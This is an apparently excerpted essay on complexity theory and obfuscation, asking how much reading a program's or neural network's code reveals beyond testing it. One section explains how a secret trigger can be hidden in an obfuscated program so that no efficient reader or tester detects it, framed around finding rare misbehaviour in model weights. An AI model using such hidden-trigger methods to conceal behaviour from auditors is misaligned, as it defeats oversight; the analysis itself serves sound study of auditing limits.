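The standard test case is whether any input makes a circuit output 1. Suppose a tester has to distinguish a function that always outputs 0 from one that outputs 1 on a single random input of *n* bits. After *q* queries, the chance of having found that input is at most *q*/2ⁿ, and a tester who hasn't found it has seen only zeros, as with the first function. Being right at least two-thirds of the time on each function therefore takes at least 2ⁿ/3 queries. For 100 input bits, that is about 4 × 10²⁹ queries, or 13 trillion years at a billion queries per second. A quantum computer would still need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) queries.

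Knowing a bound on the circuit's size doesn't help, because a circuit that checks for one particular 100-bit string needs at most 200 gates, and the function that always outputs 0 also has circuits of that size.

If we give the tester the circuit, the task becomes circuit satisfiability (Circuit-SAT). *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) uses the two problems to examine what distinguishes a black box from a small circuit. The black-box problem has been proved hard, but Circuit-SAT has not. Circuit-SAT is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, because checking an input only requires running the circuit on it. It is also NP-complete, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

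The Black-Box Hypothesis implies that P and NP are different. If they were equal, an efficient algorithm would solve Circuit-SAT, so the property "outputs 1 on some input" would be in white-box BPP. The property isn't in black-box BPP, because testing it takes 2ⁿ/3 queries, which grows faster than any polynomial in *n* and the circuit size, 2*n*, so the hypothesis would be false.

Proving the hypothesis would therefore also settle the P versus NP problem, which was still open in early December 2026. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the *Computational Complexity* blog, predicts that neither people nor AI will settle it soon, although AI had by then proved the Riemann hypothesis.

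### Why the unobfuscatable functions don't refute it

The previous section described functions whose secrets anyone can extract from any equivalent circuit but no efficient tester can find. Barak and colleagues used them to refute a version of the conjecture for promise problems, in which the algorithm has to be right only on circuits from a specified set. In their problem, the circuit is promised to compute some member of the unobfuscatable family, and the algorithm must decide whether the first bit of that member's secret is 1. Someone with the circuit can answer this and an efficient tester can't, so the promise version is false if one-way functions exist.

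The main conjecture includes no promise about the input circuit, so the algorithm has to decide a property of the function for every circuit. One could try the property "computes a member of the family whose secret starts with 1". The extraction procedure may produce a candidate for the original program, but the algorithm must then check that the candidate and the circuit agree on all inputs. This means deciding whether the XOR of their outputs is ever 1, which is Circuit-SAT again. Without the check, the answer might not be a property of the function, because the extraction goes through the circuit gate by gate and might give different results on two equivalent circuits if their function is outside the family.

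Barak and colleagues looked for guidance by trying three ways of extending Rice's theorem to promise problems in its original setting, Turing machines. One holds and two fail, so the results didn't indicate whether the main conjecture is true. They also suggested that the promise version might be false without any assumption about one-way functions. If BPP algorithms can solve everything in NP, both versions are false because of Circuit-SAT, so it would be enough to refute the promise version assuming they can't.

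### What a counterexample would make possible

Disproving the main hypothesis also seems difficult. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that certain kinds of counterexample would give a much faster way to solve Circuit-SAT.

The theorem depends on sensitivity, which is the number of inputs for which changing a function *f*'s output on that input alone changes whether *f* has a given property. For the property "outputs 1 on some input", the function that always outputs 0 has the maximum sensitivity, 2ⁿ, because changing any output to 1 gives it the property. High sensitivity makes a property hard to test, because a tester that skips a sensitive input can't distinguish *f* from the function that differs from it only there. If the sensitivity is *s*, a tester that is right two-thirds of the time needs about 2*s*/3 queries.

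A strong counterexample to the hypothesis is a property in white-box BPP for which, at almost every input length, some function has exponentially high sensitivity and a circuit of subexponential size. Subexponential means 2^o(*n*), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. If a strong counterexample exists, the theorem implies that a family of subexponential-size circuits solves Circuit-SAT for *n*-input circuits of subexponential size. The family has a separate circuit for each input length, and nobody has to know how to find them.

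The proof uses the reader's algorithm for the property to detect whether a circuit *C* ever outputs 1:

1. Add random constraints to *C* so that few satisfying inputs remain. Each constraint requires the parity of a random subset of the input bits to have a given value, which removes about half of the satisfying inputs. A method due to Valiant and Vazirani produces *n* circuits with different numbers of constraints. If *C* has a satisfying input, then with probability at least 1/2, one of them has exactly one.
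2. XOR the input with a random string, which moves the single satisfying input to a random position.
3. XOR the resulting circuit's output with a circuit for the sensitive function *f*. If *C* has no satisfying input, the combined circuit still computes *f*. If exactly one is left, the combined circuit differs from *f* on one random input.
4. Run the reader's algorithm on the combined circuit. If its answer differs from the correct answer for *f*, then *C* has a satisfying input.

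If *f* has the maximum sensitivity, any single change affects the property, so this finds a satisfiable circuit at least half the time. In general, the success probability is at least half of *s*/2ⁿ. With *s* = 2^(*n*/2), it is only about 2^(−*n*/2), so repeating the procedure until it succeeds would take exponentially long.

Paturi and Pudlák had found a way around this. They take a procedure that succeeds with probability 2^(−*n*/2) and make it use only about *n*/2 random bits, while ensuring that some choice of those bits still succeeds. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a Circuit-SAT problem with about *n*/2 inputs, and the procedure solves that problem with probability about 2^(−*n*/4). Each round halves the exponent but makes the circuit larger. If the number of rounds grows slowly with *n*, the success probability is high enough and the circuit small enough to keep the total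 running time subexponential.

The theorem covers every counting property. For any such property, there is a number *k* such that changing the number of ones from *k* − 1 to *k* changes whether a function has the property. If *k* is at least half of 2ⁿ, a function with *k* ones is sensitive at each of its ones. Otherwise, a function with *k* − 1 ones is sensitive at each of its zeros. Either way, the sensitivity is at least 2ⁿ/2, and a small circuit can compute a suitable function by checking whether its input, read as a number, is below a threshold. For counting properties the conclusion is even stronger, because Circuit-SAT would have polynomial-size circuits.

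A different argument shows that it is hard to decide whether a circuit has an equivalent with at most *t* gates. Suppose we AND the output of a circuit *C* with a random function of some additional inputs. If *C* never outputs 1, the result is always 0 and has a tiny circuit. Otherwise, fixing *C*'s inputs to values that make it output 1 leaves the random function, which almost certainly needs a large circuit, so the combined circuit must be large too. An efficient test for small equivalents would therefore solve Circuit-SAT. This is close to Rice's original proof, with satisfiability in place of halting.

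Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false exactly when Circuit-SAT is easy. One direction is straightforward, but their theorem proves the other only for some counterexamples. It doesn't cover a property that is hard to test but highly sensitive only at functions that need large circuits, and such a property could exist. They asked whether the sensitivity conjecture, which says that any property requiring many queries has high sensitivity somewhere, would help. Hao Huang proved that conjecture in 2019, but his result doesn't guarantee that the function where the property is sensitive has a small circuit. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) still described the hypothesis as a major open problem.

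### Weaker readers and simpler code

Chapman and Williams generalised the hypothesis by varying both the kind of code and the power of the reader, and proved some cases outright. In one, the code can be any circuit, but the reader is a polynomial-size circuit from the constant-depth class AC⁰, which can't compute the parity of a long string. Suppose such a reader could decide a property of the function that distinguishes some circuit *C* from circuits that always output 0. For any string *y*, one can build *y* into a circuit that computes *C*(*x*) AND parity(*y*). This circuit behaves like *C* if *y* has odd parity and always outputs 0 otherwise. The reader's answer would then give the parity of *y*, which is impossible. So for each input length, an AC⁰ reader can't decide any non-trivial property of the function.

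This is less impressive than it sounds. These readers can't even run the circuits they are reading, since "outputs 0 when every input bit is 0" is also a non-trivial property. A researcher with a network's weights can run the network, and the open question is how much more they can do.

Another result covers nondeterministic circuits, which have extra input bits and accept an input if some setting of those bits makes the output 1. If the reader can be any polynomial-size circuit, the hypothesis for this kind of code is equivalent to the claim that some NP problems lack polynomial-size circuits. But again, running such code already requires a search. For ordinary circuits, Chapman and Williams use the 2017 theorem to show that the hypothesis restricted to counting properties holds for polynomial-size readers exactly when Circuit-SAT has no polynomial-size circuits.

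For simple enough code, reading can have a provable advantage. A read-once branching program is a flowchart that tests one input bit at a time and never tests the same bit twice on any path. A reader can easily find out whether it ever outputs 1 by checking for a path from the start to a 1, while a tester needs exponentially many queries. Impagliazzo and colleagues therefore note that the hypothesis is false for these programs, with no unproved assumptions. It is true for monotone read-once formulas, which use only AND and OR and mention each variable once, because a tester can reconstruct the whole formula from about *n*² queries.

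Chapman and Williams point out that formal verification, which uses algorithms to prove facts about programs, is most useful where the hypothesis fails. In those cases, an efficient algorithm that reads the code can settle a question about behaviour that efficient testing can't.

### Faster satisfiability algorithms in 2026

In 2017, theorists had good reason to doubt that strong counterexamples exist, because they would have contradicted a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes time 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* > 0. 3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas that AND together many clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic followed with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which also counts the satisfying inputs. For these formulas, reading therefore beats testing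 by more than most theorists expected, since a tester still needs about 2ⁿ queries.

The new algorithms don't refute the Black-Box Hypothesis, because subexponential time can still be far more than polynomial time. They also achieve less than a strong counterexample would, because the usual translation of a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for each gate. The algorithms therefore beat trying all inputs only if the number of gates grows at most slightly faster than the number of inputs. A 100-fragment prompt for a language model takes about 1,600 bits, while the circuit for a model with 7 billion weights has billions of gates. The theorem's conclusion would still be remarkable, because it covers circuits of any subexponential size.

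Theorists have also fallen back on weaker assumptions. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) discusses the Satisfiability Hypothesis, under which no algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas *L* bits long in time 2^(*L*^*c*) for any fixed *c* below 1. The new algorithms don't save enough time to contradict it. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this type don't improve on the best earlier ones for general 3-SAT until the formula has about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

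In November 2026, Anthropic also proved that VP and VNP are different, which is an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. According to the same blog, this doesn't imply the corresponding result for ordinary circuits, and the two kinds can behave very differently. For example, you can test whether an arithmetic circuit computes a nonzero polynomial by running it on random numbers. If the degree is at most 100 and each input is a random whole number from 1 to 10,000, a nonzero polynomial gives 0 at most 1% of the time. A low-degree polynomial over the whole numbers can't be zero everywhere except at one hidden input, so a few random runs detect a nonzero polynomial as well as reading the circuit does.

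### How hard is it to read a neural network?

Networks raise the same difficulties as circuits. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) considers networks of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It proves that deciding whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits is NP-complete.

The hardness proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. For a clause with three terms, each 1 if true and 0 if false, one ReLU neuron computes max(0, 1 − their sum). Its output is 1 if all three terms are false and 0 otherwise. Subtracting this output from 1 gives 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if not, and adding the results gives the number of satisfied clauses. The formula is satisfiable if and only if this number can equal the total number of clauses. (Further neurons ensure that the inputs are close to 0 or 1.) A general and efficient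 method for verifying ReLU networks would therefore prove that P = NP.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, studies a task closer to what interpretability researchers do. These researchers use "circuit" to mean a part of a network responsible for some behaviour. A typical task is to find the smallest part that gives the same output as the whole network, either on one input or on all of them. The paper proves that many versions of this task are intractable, and that some remain so when the network's depth or other features are limited, or when an approximate answer is enough. More modest tasks are feasible, such as finding a part that gives the same output and needs at least one of its neurons to do so.

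These results differ in how strongly they favour running a network over reading it. Verification concerns the function the network computes, so queries could in principle answer the same question, and the theorem shows that reading offers no efficient general shortcut unless P = NP. Circuit discovery concerns the network's structure. Two networks that compute the same function can have different smallest circuits, so no number of queries to the whole network could identify them. That task requires reading the weights, even though doing so may take a lot of computation.

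All these hardness results are about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method works for every network, but the results don't identify any particular network that is hard to read. For a single fixed network and a yes-or-no question, either "print yes" or "print no" is a fast, correct program, although we may not know which. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes a similar point about Rice's theorem, which doesn't rule out deciding whether one particular function has a property. The networks in the hardness proof are also built by writing formulas into the weights, and training might rarely or never produce anything like them.

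Satisfiability problems are NP-complete, but software often solves them well in practice. Katz and colleagues had similar success with a verifier for neural networks, which they ran on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. It proved that some safety properties hold for every input in a specified range and found counterexamples to others. Five 32-bit inputs have about 10⁴⁸ possible combinations, so nobody could have established the proven properties by testing alone. But these networks are tiny compared with language models, and some checks still took many hours.

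The lower bound for testers is also a worst case, because it assumes the behaviour occurs on a single input that could be anywhere. If a network misbehaves on a tenth of its inputs, 44 random tests have a 99% chance of catching at least one instance, without anyone reading the weights. Reading has the most to offer when the misbehaviour is too rare to turn up in tests, and neither the Black-Box Hypothesis nor NP-completeness establishes how hard it is to find such misbehaviour in the weights of a real trained network.

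## The case that a program's form can be made to reveal only its function

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscation method can hide, for every program, everything that queries don't reveal, so they also proposed a more modest goal. The obfuscated code may reveal what a program computes, but not how. If two programs of equal size compute the same function, their obfuscated versions should be impossible to tell apart. An obfuscator that achieves this can also hide some simple facts about the function.

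### Two recipes for one polynomial

*Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) starts from the polynomial (*x* + *y*)¹⁶ − (*x* − *y*)¹⁶. A program can compute it as written, with two 16th powers and a subtraction, or in expanded form, as a sum of eight terms from 32*x*¹⁵*y* to 32*xy*¹⁵. Anyone with the code can see which form the programmer chose.

One way to hide how a polynomial was originally written is to expand it and sort its terms in a fixed order before publishing the program. All programs for the same polynomial then become the same text, called a canonical form, so the text can't reveal which program it came from.

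Canonical forms can be enormous. The product (*x*₁ + *y*₁)(*x*₂ + *y*₂)…(*x*₃₀ + *y*₃₀) takes 59 additions and multiplications as written, but expands to more than a billion terms. Zhandry and Ma (2016) point out in *Notes for Lecture 18* that an efficient canonical form for circuits would make P equal NP, because anyone could then check whether two circuits are equivalent by comparing their forms.

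Jain and colleagues explain the solution by analogy with pseudorandomness. A pseudorandom string isn't random, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a random one. Similarly, the published versions of two equivalent programs can differ, as long as no efficient reader can tell which version came from which program.

An obfuscator of this kind has to make random choices. If it always produced the same output for a given circuit, a reader who suspected a particular original could obfuscate it and compare the results. To prevent this, the obfuscator would have to produce identical outputs for equivalent circuits, which would mean computing a canonical form.

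### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Like a virtual black-box obfuscator, an indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) must preserve the circuit's function and may enlarge the circuit only polynomially. Its security condition applies to any two circuits *C*₁ and *C*₂ that have the same size and compute the same function. For any efficient algorithm *A* that reads code and outputs one bit, Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₁)) = 1] and Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₂)) = 1] may differ only by an amount negligible in the size of the circuits. Unlike the virtual black-box condition, this one involves neither queries nor a simulator.

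The two circuits for three-bit parity have different sizes: the chain has eight gates and the table has 14. We first pad both with idle gates, whose outputs go nowhere, until they are equally large. The guarantee means little for tiny circuits, so padding also strengthens it. If a reader then guesses "chain" for 70% of obfuscated chains, the same reader must also guess "chain" for almost exactly 70% of obfuscated tables, so the guesses are almost useless for telling the two apart.

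Anyone can trace the gates and wires of the obfuscated circuit, but an efficient reader can't find out from them whether some wire in the original carried the XOR of *a* and *b*. Knowing that would reveal whether the original was the chain, which has such a wire, or the table, which doesn't.

This kind of obfuscation is easy with unlimited time. Barak and colleagues describe an obfuscator that goes through all circuits of the original's size in dictionary order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. It turns equivalent circuits of equal size into the same circuit, so nobody can tell from the result which one was the original. But it is far too slow to use, because checking that two circuits with 100 input bits agree could mean comparing them on 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. Cryptographers first proposed a candidate for an efficient obfuscator in 2013, and Jain and colleagues later constructed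 one from three well-studied assumptions.

### As good as any other obfuscator

An obvious weakness of the definition is that it compares only circuits that compute the same function and gives no intuitive assurance that the obfuscated code hides anything in particular. Goldwasser and Rothblum made this criticism in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007) and noted that the slow obfuscator may output a small, neat circuit, which for some functions reveals a great deal.

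"On Best-Possible Obfuscation" proposed a definition with a clearer meaning than indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator is best-possible if anything an efficient reader can learn from the obfuscated program can also be learned efficiently from *any* equivalent program of the same size as the original. Formally, for every efficient reader *L* there must be an efficient simulator *S* such that, for all equivalent circuits *C*₁ and *C*₂ of equal size, no efficient test can distinguish *L*(*O*(*C*₁)) from *S*(*C*₂).

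The simulator in the virtual black-box definition could only query the program, but the simulator here is given a program. This definition can therefore let the reader output a long string instead of a single bit. A reader who copies the obfuscated program gains nothing, because the simulator also has a program to work from.

The two definitions are equivalent for efficient obfuscators. Suppose *O* is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator and *L* is any efficient reader. Given *C*₂, the simulator obfuscates it and runs *L* on the result, producing *L*(*O*(*C*₂)). If some efficient test could distinguish this from *L*(*O*(*C*₁)), then running *L* followed by that test would distinguish *O*(*C*₁) from *O*(*C*₂), which would violate the definition of iO.

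For the other direction, suppose *O* is best-possible and let *L* be the reader that outputs the obfuscated code unchanged. Given *C*₂, the simulator for *L* must produce output indistinguishable from *O*(*C*₁), and also from *O*(*C*₂), since *C*₂ is equivalent to itself. If the simulator's output differs from each by at most ε in any test, *O*(*C*₁) and *O*(*C*₂) differ by at most 2ε.

The simulator in the first half has to run the obfuscator, so the obfuscator must be efficient. The dictionary-order obfuscator isn't efficient, and it may reveal things that the original program hid. Goldwasser and Rothblum knew of no best-possible obfuscator, even a slow one.

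Barak and colleagues had already proved a similar result, which shows how padding strengthens the guarantee. Suppose a better obfuscator *O*′ turns circuits of 1,000 gates into circuits of a million. Pad a 1,000-gate circuit *C* with 999,000 idle gates and apply iO to it. The padded circuit and *O*′(*C*) are equivalent and the same size, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. Anyone who has *O*′(*C*) can apply iO to it, so the obfuscated version of *O*′(*C*) can't reveal more than *O*′(*C*) does. The padded and obfuscated *C* therefore hides at least as much as *O*′(*C*), and producing it doesn't require running *O*′ or knowing how it works.

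Canetti and Wee designed special obfuscators for password checkers. A programmer could instead write a checker that contains the password in plain text, pad it to a sufficient length and apply indistinguishability obfuscation. If any of the special obfuscators is secure, the resulting program is too.

### What a reader can still learn

The guarantee is that the obfuscated program hides a fact about the original if at least one equivalent program of the same size hides it. This covers comments, traces of old bugs and the choice between two algorithms. The obfuscated program may still reveal anything that every such program reveals.

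Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) also removes many watermarks. A software company might mark each customer's copy in a way that doesn't affect its output, so that it can trace leaks. Barak and colleagues proved that iO erases such marks. If the company's detector still found the mark in an obfuscated copy, it could distinguish that copy from an obfuscated version of the unmarked program, padded to the same size, which iO rules out. A customer could therefore remove the mark by obfuscating the program, without knowing where the mark was. The proof doesn't apply to a mark that changes the output on one randomly chosen input, because that mark alters the function. Barak and colleagues suggest that obfuscation would help protect such a mark by hiding where the change is.

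The second group includes the program's output on any given input and the secrets of the unobfuscatable families, which anyone can extract from any equivalent circuit. The original's size isn't fully protected either, because the guarantee applies only to pairs of programs of equal size. A very large obfuscated program can't have come from a very small original, since the obfuscator may enlarge a program only polynomially.

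A best-possible obfuscation can still reveal a program's secrets. Goldwasser and Rothblum's example is the ordered binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests input bits in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, and Bryant's method computes it efficiently from any other diagram for the same function. Replacing each diagram with the smallest one is therefore perfect best-possible obfuscation, secure even against readers with unlimited time. But if the program checks a 128-bit password, its smallest diagram has a single path leading to the output 1, and the labels along that path give the password.

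No obfuscator that outputs a diagram can hide this checker's password, because anyone can shrink the diagram and follow the path to read it. A circuit for the same function may be able to hide the password. How much secrecy the guarantee provides therefore depends on which kinds of program the obfuscator may output, and general circuits leave more room for hiding information than simple diagrams do.

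### From hiding the form to hiding the function

The definition of iO requires it to hide only differences in form. If two circuits give different outputs on even one input, their obfuscated versions don't have to look alike. Cryptographers can get around this limit with a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function *G* that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a random one.

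Suppose *G* turns 128-bit seeds into 256-bit strings. For any 256-bit string *t*, let *C*ₜ be the circuit that takes a 128-bit input *x* and outputs 1 if *G*(*x*) = *t*, and 0 otherwise. Let *Z* be a circuit of the same size that always outputs 0. The argument that nobody can tell some circuits of the form *C*ₜ from *Z* has three steps:

1. Choose *t* at random. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings and at most 2¹²⁸ of them are outputs of *G*, so the chance that *t* is one of them is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Otherwise *C*ₜ never outputs 1 and is equivalent to *Z*, so iO makes the two indistinguishable.
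2. Now choose a random seed *s* and set *t* = *G*(*s*). If a reader could tell this obfuscated circuit from the one in step 1, they could also tell outputs of *G* from random strings: given a string, they would build the circuit, obfuscate it and examine the result. That would contradict the assumption that *G* is pseudorandom.
3. The obfuscated circuit from step 2 is therefore indistinguishable from the obfuscated *Z*. But it outputs 1 on input *s*, and *Z* never does.

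Outputting 1 on some input is a property of a circuit's function, so no obfuscator can remove it, but an efficient reader can't detect it in the code. A reader who flagged 99% of the circuits that output 1 on a secret seed would also flag about 99% of the circuits that always output 0.

Even without obfuscation, someone reading the code of *C*ₜ can't tell whether the circuit can output 1, because they would have to recognise whether the stored string is an output of *G*. But they would see a generator and a comparison with that string, which would look suspicious in a program that supposedly does nothing. Obfuscation removes that clue by making the circuit look like one that contains no test.

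This is a stronger obstacle than the NP-completeness results, which show only that some circuits are hard to analyse if P ≠ NP. Here anyone can produce hard cases on demand by picking a seed and running the obfuscator. Testing doesn't help either, since finding *s* by trial takes on the order of 2¹²⁸ attempts. Whoever chose *s*, though, can make the circuit output 1 whenever they like.

The same three steps work for any program *P*, not just *Z*. If someone adds a test to *P* that switches to some other behaviour when *G* applied to part of the input gives *t*, an efficient reader can't distinguish the obfuscated result from an obfuscated *P* of the same size. In principle, anyone could hide a trigger this way.

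*Program Obfuscation*, a set of lecture notes, uses the argument to build public-key encryption. The seed *s* is the private key and *t* = *G*(*s*) is the public key. To encrypt a bit *b*, the sender obfuscates a circuit that outputs *b* if its input *x* satisfies *G*(*x*) = *t*, and 0 otherwise. Unlike in Diffie and Hellman's proposal, the encrypted message is an obfuscated program. The recipient runs it on *s* and gets *b*. To everyone else, it looks like an obfuscated circuit that always outputs 0, whichever bit it contains.

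The example also shows why the dictionary-order obfuscator isn't best-possible. Goldwasser and Rothblum describe a version that looks for the smallest equivalent circuit. If *t* is not an output of *G*, that version replaces *C*ₜ with a circuit that obviously always outputs 0. No efficient reader could have learned from the original code that the output is always 0.

### Hidden tests without general obfuscation

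Programs that perform a secret test can be obfuscated by assuming only that a problem called learning with errors (LWE) is hard. The problem is to recover secret numbers from many linear equations whose results are each slightly wrong. Cryptographers believe this is hard and already base many encryption schemes on it. The assumption is more established than the several that general-purpose obfuscation requires, so the case for these programs does not depend on general-purpose obfuscation.

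Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, showed how to obfuscate any program that computes an efficient function *f* of its input and outputs 1 if the result equals a target *y*. Their proof assumes that LWE is hard and that *y* is sufficiently unpredictable, even to someone who knows *f*. An efficient reader then can't distinguish the obfuscated program from a dummy that anyone could generate from the sizes of *f* and *y* alone. The code therefore hides both *f* and *y*, and no efficient reader can find an input that makes the program output 1.

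Goyal, Koppula and Waters (2022), in *Lockable Obfuscation*, independently reached essentially the same result. They observed that several earlier constructions used iO on programs that compute a value *s* from the input and then check whether *G*(*s*) equals a stored string. Their method can directly replace iO in these constructions, with *s* as the target.

The function *f* may even contain a secret key. One of Wichs and Zirdelis's examples is a program that decrypts a message with a built-in key and outputs 1 if the decrypted text is *y*. Publishing the obfuscated program doesn't endanger the encryption scheme if *y* is unpredictable enough. This doesn't conflict with the 2001 theorem, which shows that an encryption program can give away its key to anyone who holds it, because a program that nearly always outputs 0 gives its users much less information.

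Wichs and Zirdelis argue that publishing a program can be useful to people who have additional information about *y*, even if nobody else can find an input on which it outputs anything but 0. Earlier work had shown that no method can protect every program whose output is 0 on nearly all inputs if readers may have side information. Wichs and Zirdelis's method protects a large class of these programs.

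The zero-circuit argument also does not need full iO. It compares only circuits that always output 0, so a weaker obfuscator that makes just those circuits indistinguishable would be enough. Both papers show how to build one by combining their own method with witness encryption, which locks a message with a puzzle so that anyone who has a solution can read it. Wichs and Zirdelis left open whether such an obfuscator could be extended to all circuits.

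### When a program has to ask for help

Goldwasser and Rothblum also found a setting in which no efficient obfuscator can hide even a harmless detail. In this setting, any program can query a public random function *R* that no program contains, and observers can see each query.

A password checker can store a random string *r* and the value *R*(*p*, *r*) instead of the password *p* itself. It tests a guess *x* by querying *R*(*x*, *r*) and comparing the result with the stored value. Two checkers with the same password but different strings *r* compute the same function, except with negligible probability, so *r* is a matter of form and a good obfuscator should hide it. But the obfuscator's only information about *p* is the stored value, so the obfuscated checker must still query *R*(*x*, *r*) for nearly every guess. An observer can therefore run it on a random guess and see whether a suspected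 *r* appears in its queries.

Ordinary circuits do all their work internally and make no such requests, so this attack doesn't rule out iO for them. Even if the obfuscated version computed the same intermediate value, a reader might be unable to recognise it among the other wires. Goldwasser and Rothblum concluded that an obfuscator handling every circuit for a password checker would have to disguise complex internal computations, a task that in 2007 seemed to require significant progress.

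### Readers with unlimited time

iO guarantees security only against efficient readers. A reader with unlimited time can always learn everything about the function by running the program on all inputs, but a stronger guarantee, statistical security, would hide the form even from them. The obfuscated versions of two equivalent circuits would follow almost the same probability distribution, so no amount of computation would help to tell them apart.

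Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that this is almost certainly impossible, even for 3-CNF formulas, the kind used in 3-SAT. Their simplest argument assumes an obfuscator that never changes the function and gives equivalent formulas exactly the same distribution. Suppose someone wants to prove that a formula φ is unsatisfiable, meaning that it has no satisfying assignment. They take a formula ψ of the same size that is obviously unsatisfiable. If φ is also unsatisfiable, the two are equivalent, so some random choices make the obfuscator turn them into the same circuit. If φ is satisfiable, no random choices can do this, because the obfuscated versions compute different functions. The random choices are therefore a short proof that φ is unsatisfiable, which anyone can check by running the obfuscator twice.

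A satisfying assignment is a short proof that a formula is satisfiable. Theorists don't expect every unsatisfiable formula to have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, because then NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which the answer "no" has a short proof.

Goldwasser and Rothblum's general theorem is that if 3-CNF formulas have statistically secure best-possible obfuscation, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The hierarchy sorts problems by how many times their definitions alternate between "there is" and "for all". "Is there an input on which this circuit outputs 1?" is on the first level. "Is there a circuit with at most *t* gates that agrees with this one on all inputs?" is on the second, and each further alternation adds a level. A collapse to the second level would mean that further alternations never produce harder problems. The theorem holds even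 if the obfuscated versions differ slightly in distribution. It covers best-possible obfuscators of any speed, because the proof runs only the simulator, which is efficient by definition. For iO, it applies only to efficient obfuscators, because the dictionary-order method is slow but perfectly secure.

Volkovich (2021), in *The Final Nail in the Coffin of Statistically-Secure Obfuscator*, showed that a requirement much weaker than statistical security already has this kind of consequence. The proof works as long as the obfuscated versions of two equivalent formulas are sometimes identical, however rarely. So if NP and coNP are different, every efficient obfuscator that never changes the function has some pairs of equivalent circuits whose obfuscated versions are never identical. For these pairs, the obfuscator makes the original's form infeasible to recover but doesn't erase it, because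 a reader with unlimited time could always tell which of the two circuits the code came from by trying all the obfuscator's random choices on both.

Volkovich also extended the theorem to obfuscators that occasionally change the function, and to readers with strong but limited powers. Suppose a reader could instantly learn whether a function has a circuit with at most *s* gates, given the function's complete table of outputs. An efficient obfuscator that never changes the function and is secure against all efficient readers with this ability would again imply that NP equals coNP.

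### If P equals NP

These theorems don't prove that statistical security is impossible, and any unconditional proof would have to show that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, every problem in the polynomial hierarchy can be solved in polynomial time, including finding the smallest circuit that agrees with a given one on all inputs. Barak and colleagues' slow obfuscator, which outputs that circuit, would then run in polynomial time. It gives equivalent circuits identical code, so it hides their form perfectly, even from readers with unlimited time.

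But such an obfuscator would be of little use to anyone with a secret. If P = NP, a reader can quickly find an input on which a circuit outputs 1, if there is one, and so can extract the password from any checker or the seed *s* from *C*ₜ. Pseudorandom generators and one-way functions don't exist then, so step 2 of the zero-circuit argument fails. The obfuscator would erase the programmer's comments and choice of algorithm, but a reader could still easily find out nearly everything they might want to know about the program's behaviour.

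So iO alone can't guarantee that one-way functions exist. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, proved that it does if NP problems are hard, in the sense that no efficient randomised algorithm solves all of them, even if it has to work only for infinitely many input lengths.

For obfuscators that never change the function, the one-way function is simple. It maps the obfuscator's random choices to the resulting obfuscated version of *Z*, the circuit that always outputs 0. Anyone who could invert it, recovering suitable random choices from the obfuscated code, could test whether a circuit *C* ever outputs 1. They would obfuscate *C* and look for random choices that turn a *Z* of the same size into exactly that code. If *C* outputs 1 on some input, no such choices exist. If it doesn't, the obfuscated *C* is indistinguishable from an obfuscated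 *Z*, so the inversion succeeds about as often as usual. Repeating this a few times would solve Circuit-SAT.

If the obfuscator sometimes makes mistakes, some random choices might turn *Z* into the same code as a satisfiable *C*, and the test would give the wrong answer. Komargodski and colleagues dealt with this by obfuscating circuits twice and estimating how many random choices lead from one version to the next, instead of checking whether any do. One-way functions are enough to build pseudorandom generators, so if NP problems are hard in this sense, anyone with an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator has everything the zero-circuit argument requires.

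## The case that weights save computation more than they add information

A tester with unlimited time could run a program on every input, and reading the code would then add only facts about how the program is written. On this view, weights are useful to an examiner mainly because they allow some questions about behaviour to be answered with much less computation.

### What unlimited queries would settle

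Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and accepts prompts of exactly ten tokens. There are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible prompts. A tester who entered them all and recorded the model's scores for the next token would have a table of the complete function. From the table, the tester could work out whether any prompt makes the model output a given word, how many prompts do, and how much the output changes when one prompt token changes. The weights would add no information on these questions. But at a billion prompts per second, the table would take about 3 × 10³³ years to complete, and each additional token in the prompt would multiply that time by 100,000.

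Testers can sometimes identify a function with far fewer queries if they have unlimited time to analyse the answers. Suppose they know that a program computes a certain pseudorandom function with one-bit outputs, but not its 128-bit key. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining keys, so after 200 queries the chance that any wrong key still fits is about 2⁻⁷². The answers then determine the key, but nobody knows how to extract it from them without an astronomically long search, whereas someone with the code can read it directly.

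If a program outputs 1 on only one secret input, analysing its answers for longer doesn't help find that input, because the answers contain almost no information about it until someone tests it.

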